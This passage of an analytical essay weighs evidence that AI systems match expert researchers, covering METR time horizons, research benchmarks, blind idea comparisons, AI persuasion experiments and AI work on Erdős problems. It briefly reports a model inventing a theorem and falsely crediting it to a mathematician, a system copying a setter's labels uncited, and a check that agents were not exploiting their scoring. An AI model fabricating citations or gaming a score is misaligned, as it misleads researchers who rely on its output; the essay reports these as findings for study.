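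Both figures for 40 hours are extrapolations, since the old suite had no tasks that long. The logistic curve also implies a strangely short 99 percent horizon of about seven seconds. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that 50 percent is a low bar and that the graph leaves out reliability, which he considers the main weakness of these systems. Unreliability matters less in tasks where a computer can easily check each attempt, such as formal proofs, than in laboratory work.

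### Extrapolating to general relativity

Einstein worked on general relativity for eight years, from 1907 to 1915. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 16,000 hours, a generous figure because he did other physics in the same years. Starting from the 16 hours of Mythos Preview, the horizon would have to grow a thousandfold, or about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Counting from May 2026, when METR added the model to its chart, the arithmetic gives these dates:

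| Doubling time | Time for ten doublings | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2.4 years | October 2028 |
| 4 months | 3.3 years | September 2029 |
| 196 days | 5.4 years | September 2031 |

Using the 80 percent horizon would add two more doublings, because Naam puts Mythos Preview at four hours on that measure in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. But none of these dates is meaningful, and better data on the doubling time would not change that.

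METR has no tasks of 16,000 hours, or close to it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, extrapolated only to software tasks that take a person a month, and only if the results generalise to real work. A month is about 170 working hours, so 16,000 hours, or eight years of work, is nearly a hundred times longer. Even within METR's present suite, difficulty rises unevenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming an even rise. They found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so moving from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet advanced through this easier range, so their rate of growth is a poor guide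 to later doublings.

The human baseline is also missing. METR could time several skilled people on a four-hour task and average the times of those who succeeded, but for general relativity it would have only Einstein's time. Most competent physicists of 1907 would not have produced the theory in eight years, and perhaps not in eighty, so "16,000 hours" reflects how long Einstein took and is a poor measure of the work's difficulty.

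Like an examination question, a METR task needs a test for success written in advance. Nobody could have written such a test for general relativity in 1907 without already having the theory.

### Research engineering with a budget

Some tests are closer to what researchers do because they set a goal and measure how far a person or an agent gets. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR, 2024) consists of seven problems in machine-learning research, such as making a piece of code run faster on a graphics chip. More than 60 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

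Whether the agents or the experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents tried many ideas quickly, while people gained more from additional time. Someone could therefore truthfully report either side as the winner by choosing the time limit.

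*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of 20 recent machine-learning papers without the original code. A detailed marking scheme awards partial credit. The best agent in the main test, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0 percent. On a subset of three papers, the best of three attempts by doctoral-level researchers scored 41.4 percent after 48 hours, compared with 26.6 percent for o1. Reproducing a paper is research work, but someone else has already chosen the question and found that the method works.

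In 2026 METR used a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, to compare people and agents by cost, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes. Volunteers in the contest compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Over 82 improvements since May 2024, they had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that each further gain of one percent took about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour. Contributors spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

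METR then gave six models the record from March 2026 and up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, turned out to be noise. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved the record by about 1 and 1.5 percent, respectively. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person give equal value. The agent is cheaper only below this budget. The estimates for the six models ranged from zero to $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 percent of the agents' ideas were usable in principle but that many were not very original.

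These results are the most direct evidence here on expert work by the models of 2025, and they do not support the claim that the models equal experts. They cover only one project, which volunteers had already optimised heavily, leaving little room for easy gains. METR also stresses that the estimate of human cost is very uncertain.

### One model in two harnesses

PaperBench scores also depended heavily on the harness, the software that runs the model. When the researchers changed the harness so that a model could not stop early and had to work step by step, o1's score rose from 13.2 to 24.4 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0 to 16.1 percent, reversing their ranking.

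ARC-AGI-3 is a more extreme case. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5 percent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published on 3 September, reports that the model scored 62.7 percent in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent in a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text a model takes as input.

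Both scores depend on the harness as well as the model. The first harness, which treats all companies' models alike, is better for comparing Astra with a competitor. The score from the second is closer to what an agent built on Astra can do.

The effect is sometimes smaller. When METR moved its old tasks to new testing software, the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes and that of Opus 4.5 fell from 289 to 270. Both changes were well within the confidence intervals.

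### Measurements inside the laboratories

The companies can observe how agents perform on the work their own researchers give them, which no benchmark measures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often agents complete such tasks without human help. The rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

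Success rates varied widely by type of task. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents completed 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing software to run finished models. Work that looked finished could still contain mistakes that took people considerable time to correct. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that OpenAI also cautioned that part of the rise might come from changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate. If researchers learn which tasks agents do well and delegate only those, the success rate will rise even if the model stays the same.

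METR's formula allows a rough comparison if the two October figures represent tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale. The odds of success then fall by 37 percent each time task length doubles, close to the one-third found for Opus 4.5. The curve through both points gives a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 10 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of about 16 minutes. Naam also gets 16 minutes after adjusting OpenAI's data for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and gives nine minutes for similar data from Google.

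Naam calculates that forecasts based on METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's figure. Part of that gap comes from extrapolating the chart to newer models, since the four hours measured for Mythos Preview is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Another part may come from timing different people, because an OpenAI researcher who knows the code needs less time than METR's newcomers. The rest probably comes from the messiness of real work. METR found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

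Using a different measure, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. One weakness is that Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It concluded in November that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, so if the speed doubled, it would have risen only about 20 percent without AI. Anthropic has promised stronger safeguards at that same doubled pace, two years of progress in one, and in August it had said that it did not believe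 its models had reached that threshold (80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*).

Outsiders cannot check this estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR was sure that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR itself dismissed informal polls in which employees said the newest model made them up to 12 times faster. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still advanced research mainly by assisting people rather than by making fully autonomous contributions, so even a true doubling would be the work of people and agents together.

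OpenAI's researchers gave a similar account of where the ideas came from. Those who worked on the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra credited people with every idea they considered central. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one researcher credited key insights to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and another said that his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Several complained that agents lacked "research taste", though one had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

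## Blind comparisons with human researchers

The OpenAI researchers who complained that agents lacked research taste knew which ideas had come from an agent. They may have been right, or they may have rated the ideas lower because a machine had produced them. Blind review removes this doubt because the judges score work without knowing who produced it. Scientific conferences have long used it for papers by people, and since 2024 several teams have used it to compare the work of AI systems with that of scientists.

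### Ideas on paper

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers who study language models $300 each to write up one research idea. Each idea was about prompting, which means finding instructions that make a model perform better, and fell under one of seven topics, such as coding or factual accuracy. For every human idea, an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced one on the same topic. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in the same style. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. In the main study, 79 researchers wrote 298 blind reviews, with scores from 1 to 10.

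The AI ideas averaged 5.62 for novelty and the human ideas 4.86, a statistically significant difference. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random AI idea would score higher on novelty than a random human one about two times in three. The overall scores were almost equal, at 4.83 for the AI ideas and 4.69 for the human ideas. Reviewers found the AI ideas slightly less feasible, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

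The researchers had not submitted their best work. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43 percent of their own past ideas, which is close to the middle. The agent generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 were left after a program removed near-duplicates. It then submitted the ones it ranked highest.

Novelty scores are also a weak measure. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two groups and checked whether both groups put the same ideas near the top and the bottom. The groups agreed 56.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance and 71.9 percent for reviewers of finished papers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. A novelty score measures how unfamiliar an idea looks to someone who spends half an hour on it. An idea can look unfamiliar because nobody has thought of it,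 or because people who thought of it saw that it would fail and never published it.

### The same ideas carried out

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had people carry out the ideas. Each of 43 researchers received a random idea from a topic they had chosen, without being told its source. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the agent. The researchers could adjust the experiments but not the proposed method. They each spent an average of 103 hours and wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers then scored the papers blind.

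| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas finished with higher scores on all four, but with 43 projects that lead could be due to chance. The lead is significant on three measures if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation. Reviews of the same project are not fully independent, however, so the more cautious result, which counts projects, is more reliable.

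Chance may also explain some of the AI ideas' loss. The 24 AI ideas that people carried out had started with higher effectiveness scores than the agent's ideas in general (6.00, compared with about 5.5), and the 19 human ideas had started with lower scores than human ideas in general (4.83, compared with 5.10). If the first reviewers had been generous to these AI ideas and harsh to these human ones, a second round of reviews would have brought the scores closer together anyway. This could explain up to 0.8 of the 1.8 points by which the AI ideas fell further than the human ideas on effectiveness, but almost none of the difference on novelty, where both groups had started near their usual averages.

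The comments show that reviewers of a proposal often assumed the method would work, while reviewers of a paper could see whether it had. One AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", did not clearly improve on a simple prompt that asked for empathy. Some AI proposals also impressed reviewers by promising studies with native speakers or other human raters. In six cases, the researchers who carried out the idea replaced these studies with automatic scoring to save time and money. When Si and colleagues left out those six projects, the scores of the AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

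The 2024 result suggested that a model could already match researchers at the first step of research. Given the follow-up, it better supports the claim that the model could write proposals that appealed to reviewers. That appeal predicted the outcome poorly, because scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated on most measures, and negatively correlated for excitement about AI ideas. The researchers had probably dropped some of their own ideas because they expected them to fail, and a reviewer cannot see that judgment in a proposal. Both studies used ideas from a June 2024 model, so they are only indirect evidence about 2025 agents.

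### AI-written papers under review

Reviewers of a finished paper can see the results instead of guessing them. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent from Sakana AI that proposes a hypothesis, tests several versions of an experiment in parallel, builds on the most promising and writes the paper. The team sent three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a side event with a lower standard than the main conference. One received an average score of 6.33, within roughly the top 45 percent of submissions, and would have been accepted if the team had not withdrawn it, as agreed beforehand. The other two scored too low to be accepted.

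The successful paper tested whether an extra penalty during training helps a network combine familiar parts in new ways, and found that it does not. Reviewers liked the clear report of a negative result but wanted a better explanation of why the method should have worked. Yamada and colleagues found further faults themselves, including inaccurate captions and possible overlap between the training and test data.

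Luck plays a large part in peer review. *The AI Scientist* (2024), which describes the first version of the system, reports a correlation of only 0.14 between the scores that two reviewers gave the same ICLR paper in 2022. Submitting more papers therefore raises the chance that at least one is accepted. If three weak papers each have a 30 percent chance of acceptance, that chance is 66 percent. Sakana AI reported all three of its submissions, but a less open developer could submit fifty papers and announce only the acceptances. Ideas that fail before submission should also be counted. The team behind another system, described in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), generated about ten ideas for each one that worked, and people helped discard the rest.

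*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), an independent test of the first version of Sakana AI's system, reports that five of 12 ideas, or 42 percent, never ran because the agent could not fix its own coding errors. Another experiment was meant to compare four settings but used the same one throughout, which made the results worthless. The first version worked by modifying a code template that people had written. These failures are not evidence about the second version, which wrote the workshop paper without such a template.

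A paper by Zochi, an agent from the company Intology, met a higher standard. Intology reported that ACL 2025, a leading conference on language research, had accepted it for its main programme, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). People helped to prepare the manuscript, review it internally and reply to the reviewers.

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) presents Agents4Science as the first conference of its kind, with AI agents as the main authors and reviewers and people as co-authors and additional reviewers. The event was a useful experiment in how agents and people might work together, but acceptance there does not show that a paper meets the usual professional standard. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier findings that AI reviewers concentrate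 on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than experts do.

AI systems may also do parts of peer review better than the average reviewer. The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, tried AI reviews alongside human ones at a cost of less than a dollar per paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that in 5,834 survey responses, authors, reviewers and organisers preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy and suggestions for further research. But the survey was optional, and it measured whether people found the reviews helpful, not whether the reviews picked out the best papers.

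### Unpublished questions, graded by their authors

To get judges who knew the problem better than an ordinary reviewer does, Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but had not yet made public. An agent could not have memorised the answers or found them online. One question was about the "personas" that language models can adopt, and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the tables given to a model no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

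They gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The engineering had gone well, though. The agents repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. People intervened only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable text. Of the 11 team collaborators who were asked beforehand and answered, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

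The research itself was poor. The agents began with hypotheses much like those behind the original papers, but tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked data and soon gave them up. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few detectors without success and concluded that no detector of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. An AI reviewer in the harness never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but never started again with a different approach. Both stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

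These reviews were not blind. The judges knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions themselves. The team also discloses that some of its leading members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Still, bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, because the AI reviewer had raised many of the same objections and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. The team saw most of the same failures when it repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, although this agent spent its whole budget in about two days.

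The lack of a human baseline is a more serious gap. The original researchers had worked on their questions for months, and nobody asked a researcher to answer them in six days. A good doctoral student might have failed too. The results show that the agents' papers fell below the standard of a leading conference, but not how far the agents were behind a person given the same time. Two projects are also a very small sample, and both took place before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

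### The same model with a score to improve

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better in a study from Anthropic, where a program scored every attempt. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to find training methods that would cure small language models of ten bad habits. These included deception and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken opinion. Three to five benchmarks measured each habit. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

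closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that rose from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if there was even one benchmark it did not improve. They also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the habits. They had up to eight hours for each proposal, which the team then implemented. The agents worked in groups of five for up to 48 hours, and each could see the others' results. On all seven habits, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal, after 6.4 hours on average.

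Chen and colleagues rightly do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents saw a score after every attempt and could revise their method, while the researchers submitted a plan and never learned how it had done. The lack of feedback probably hurt the researchers badly, because a weak result on a single benchmark gave a proposal a score of zero. On three of the seven habits, no human proposal both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact.

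The agents also made about 150 attempts for each habit, compared with about four by people. If all 154 methods were equally good on average and differed only by chance, the best one would come from an agent 97 percent of the time (150/154), and the agents would win on all seven habits more than 80 percent of the time. Winning all seven is therefore weak evidence that the agents' individual ideas were better. It does show how useful it is to test 150 ideas, at about $4 an hour for each agent compared with $150 for a researcher.

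Two further results are stronger evidence for the agents. The leading method for each of the ten habits also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, so the agents had not simply learned to exploit the scoring. When the team started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas, those runs did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents did not explore widely, however. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods were versions of one technique, which built on a published one.

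The model was the same, so the difference from the study by Kirgis and colleagues is probably due to the task. Anthropic's agents started with a fixed goal and a quick, reliable score, and could improve by trial and error. The agents given the unpublished questions had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer, and did so poorly.

### Debate champions and fundraisers

AI has beaten professionals most clearly at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who held almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with a randomly chosen persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about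 something neutral.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more. Professional fundraisers shifted opinions by 5.9 points less than the AI systems did. In the last experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and experienced fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

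The AI systems' advantage seems to come from speed and volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had since received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, so the most persuasive side was not necessarily the best informed. Five to ten months later, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was too small to detect.

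This is a large, randomised experiment with highly motivated experts, and it included models from 2025 such as Claude Opus 4.1. But the debaters were known for competitive debating rather than text chats with strangers, and they were trying to persuade paid survey participants. Persuading someone is also very different from finding out what is true, so the result provides little evidence about research ability.

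### Who the experts were

On the second reading of the claim, which concerns expert work, the results depend on how much of the task people had defined in advance. AI systems beat professionals at written persuasion and, on favourable terms, at improving a fixed score. Their research ideas had no proven advantage once people had carried them out, and the systems failed when they had to judge for themselves whether a line of research was worth pursuing. Of the two strongest results against them, one comes from a 2024 model and the other from only two projects in 2026. These results rule out a general claim that agents already equalled researchers, but not the possibility that newer agents might.

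None of the studies of research compared AI with exceptional scientists.

| Study | People on the human side | Blind judges |
|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, proposals | 49 researchers, mostly doctoral students | Yes |
| Si and colleagues, ideas carried out | Authors of 19 ideas from the earlier study | Yes |
| Yamada and colleagues | Others who submitted to the workshop | Yes |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Authors of two conference submissions, who were also the judges | No |
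| Chen and colleagues | 28 researchers, 2.5 years in AI safety on average | No judges; benchmarks |

Chen and colleagues concede that their group may not represent the strongest researchers in the field. The people who wrote ideas in 2024 had a median of 125 citations, which is respectable for doctoral students but far below the count of leading researchers.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents' best method with the best human proposal for each habit, so one exceptional researcher could have changed the result. Si and colleagues compared averages, so a single great scientist would have made little difference. If one of their 49 idea writers had submitted something as original as relativity and every reviewer had given it 10 for novelty, the human average would have risen from 4.86 to about 4.96, still well below the AI ideas' 5.62.

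## Open problems in mathematics, 2025 to August 2026

Most of the evidence on the third reading of the claim, open problems, comes from mathematics, partly because experts can usually agree on whether a proof is correct, though they agree less often on whether the problem was really open. An unsolved problem can set a much higher standard than a group of doctoral students, because the best specialists may have tried it and failed, but it can also be a question that nobody has looked at for forty years.

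### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves computer programs. A user supplies a starting program and a second program that scores its output. Language models propose changes, and AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version and adds the best ones to a pool. It includes examples from the pool when it prompts the models for more changes. The method suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to score.

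AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers, using 48 multiplications of entries, with complex numbers allowed. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4×4 case in 7² = 49. The saving compounds for larger matrices because each entry can itself be a block of numbers. The work for an N×N matrix grows as N^2.792 (the exponent is log₄ 48), compared with N^2.807 for Strassen's method. A matrix with 4,096 rows has six levels of blocks, so the new method needs about 12 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's (1 − (48/49)⁶).

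Anyone can check such a result by multiplying out the formulas. A month later, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers.

AlphaEvolve's failures are also unusually visible. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it matched the best known method for 38 of 54 matrix sizes (70 percent), improved on it for 14 (26 percent), and fell short on the other two. On more than 50 other open problems, Google DeepMind reported that it matched the best known answer about three-quarters of the time and beat it about a fifth of the time. People chose all these problems and wrote the scoring programs. The method can improve a record but cannot prove that no better one is possible, for example that 47 multiplications are too few.

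### What "open" meant

Paul Erdős posed well over a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected on a website since 2023. GPT-5 found existing papers that solved ten problems the site listed as open. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and Weil deleted the post.

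OpenAI's Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke gave a more careful account of this work in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). The site then listed 685 of 1,105 problems as open, but many solutions were scattered across obscure sources, and mathematicians had forgotten some of them decades ago. Finding those papers was useful, but it was literature search. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that a later screening of 700 "open" problems addressed 13, eight of which already had published solutions. The other five solutions, covering 0.7 percent of the 700 problems, seemed to be new.

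Even a problem without a published solution may be easier than it looks. In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave Erdős problem 124 to Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The problem starts with lists of powers, such as those of 3 (1, 3, 9, 27, ...), 4 (1, 4, 16, ...) and 7 (1, 7, 49, ...). Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of numbers from these three lists, using each entry in each list at most once. He asked the same for any bases d whose fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, as they do here (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6).

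The hard version excludes the smallest powers, including the 1s. Erdős left out this condition in two papers, and Aristotle solved the version without it. The proof takes a few lines. By Brown's criterion, a known theorem, an increasing list that starts with 1 produces every whole number if each entry is at most 1 more than the sum of the earlier ones. The powers of d below a number x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Over all the bases, the powers below x therefore add up to at least x − 1, so the criterion holds. Lean confirmed that the proof was correct, but the check did not cover whether this was the question Erdős had meant to ask.

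The solution to Erdős Problem 728, in January 2026, had a stronger claim to originality. GPT-5.2 Pro produced an argument, and Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof. A contributor to Bloom's site who had often found earlier solutions to "AI-solved" problems found none this time. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first Erdős problem that an AI system solved autonomously with no known earlier solution. Still, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes it as a minor problem that was solved with known methods. Problem 397, which GPT-5.2 Pro solved in the same month, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the Mathematical Olympiad.

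### Research questions with hidden answers

In February 2026, a group of mathematicians began First Proof, a test that avoids uncertainty about whether a problem is open. They posted ten questions from their own research, along with encrypted, unpublished answers. The problems were not open in the strict sense, but no model could have copied the solutions. *First Proof* (2026) states that the test covers only the last stage of research, after someone has found the question and the right concepts. Anyone could take part, so the organisers could not verify how much people had helped the models. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto told Scientific American that he had expected two or three clearly correct solutions from public models.

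In June, the organisers ran the systems themselves on ten new questions, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help. About 30 specialists refereed the proofs without knowing which system had produced them (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). A proof passed if it needed no more than minor corrections.

| System | Proofs passed | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
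| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

Together, the systems produced passing answers to seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness both relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. ProofCouncil spent 27 times as much as the model alone and solved one more problem. It would probably have solved another if not for a technical fault.

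The answers varied widely in quality. One problem, about an equation with random noise, had taken three specialists four to five weeks. ProofCouncil solved it in a different way and proved a slightly stronger intermediate result. On a problem about Möbius bands, the three successful systems all followed a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the question. ProofCouncil copied his labels without citing him. On a geometry problem that no system solved, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who wrote the question.

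Castelvecchi reported in *Nature* that the systems had not matched top mathematicians. However, as with Humanity's Last Exam, no human score existed for comparison, because each contributor had answered only their own question and nobody had attempted all ten.

### More Erdős problems

By summer 2026, claims about Erdős problems were arriving faster than specialists could assess them. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists 50 open problems that papers claim to have resolved with AI, 14 of them connected with Erdős. One of these is problem 1196, posed by Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi, about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The survey warns that any of these papers may contain an error or repeat earlier work. It includes only reported successes, so it cannot be used to estimate how often AI systems fail.

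In Google DeepMind's search for Lean proofs, the number of attempts is known. Its agent tried all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had by then written in Lean, and it resolved nine, or 2.5 percent. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) found that the nine covered only seven problems, because some were parts or variants of the same problem. The agent had settled four of the seven beyond doubt. Whether it had settled a fifth depended on what Erdős meant by "density", and the other two remained open because the agent had resolved only some parts or a variant. The success rate is also weak evidence about hard problems, because the volunteers had chosen what to write in Lean without regard to importance.

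### Unit distances in the plane

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős, a result that changed many mathematicians' minds. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs, because each point has four nearest neighbours and each pair involves two points. The same grid has more pairs at a distance of 5. Since 25 = 5² + 0² = 3² + 4², each point has 12 neighbours at that distance, which makes about 6n pairs, and shrinking the grid fivefold puts these pairs one unit apart. At a distance of 65, each point has 36 neighbours, which makes about 18n pairs. Erdős showed that continuing in this way eventually gives more pairs than any fixed multiple of n, though the number grows only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that, for any fixed δ above zero, no arrangement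 of sufficiently many points could reach n^(1+δ) pairs.

The model's construction does reach it. A grid point corresponds to a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The proof replaces these with number systems of higher and higher degree, which form grids in spaces of many dimensions, and then projects the points onto the plane. In simplified form, a system of degree f gives n = C^f points, and each has about c^f neighbours at distance 1, where C and c are fixed numbers greater than 1. Then

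c^f = n^δ, with δ = ln c / ln C.

Since δ does not change as f grows, the number of pairs grows like n^(1+δ). The hard part is finding suitable number systems of ever higher degree without letting c fall to 1. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich supplied the tools for this in the 1960s, in a part of number theory that few geometers know.

In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians checked and simplified the argument. In their version δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and Will Sawin, one of the nine, later raised it to 0.014. The model had produced the mathematics in a single attempt, and people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the wording.

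This problem was certainly open. Noga Alon believes everyone in the field had thought about it, and Erdős had offered $500 for an answer. But Bloom suspects most of them had tried to prove the conjecture, because Erdős believed it. To find the counterexample, a mathematician would have had to doubt Erdős, persist with a generalisation of his grid that looked hopeless, and know the right number theory. Timothy Gowers measures the difficulty of a proof roughly by how many hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. He guesses this one would take few, starting with "look for a counterexample". He was relieved that the model had not proved the conjecture, since a proof would have required a major new idea. He would still have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals.

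The result therefore meets the third reading of the claim, although it provides little evidence of how often such successes occur. OpenAI had tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" without saying how many. It later measured how often its models solve this problem with different amounts of computing, but only after it knew they could solve it.

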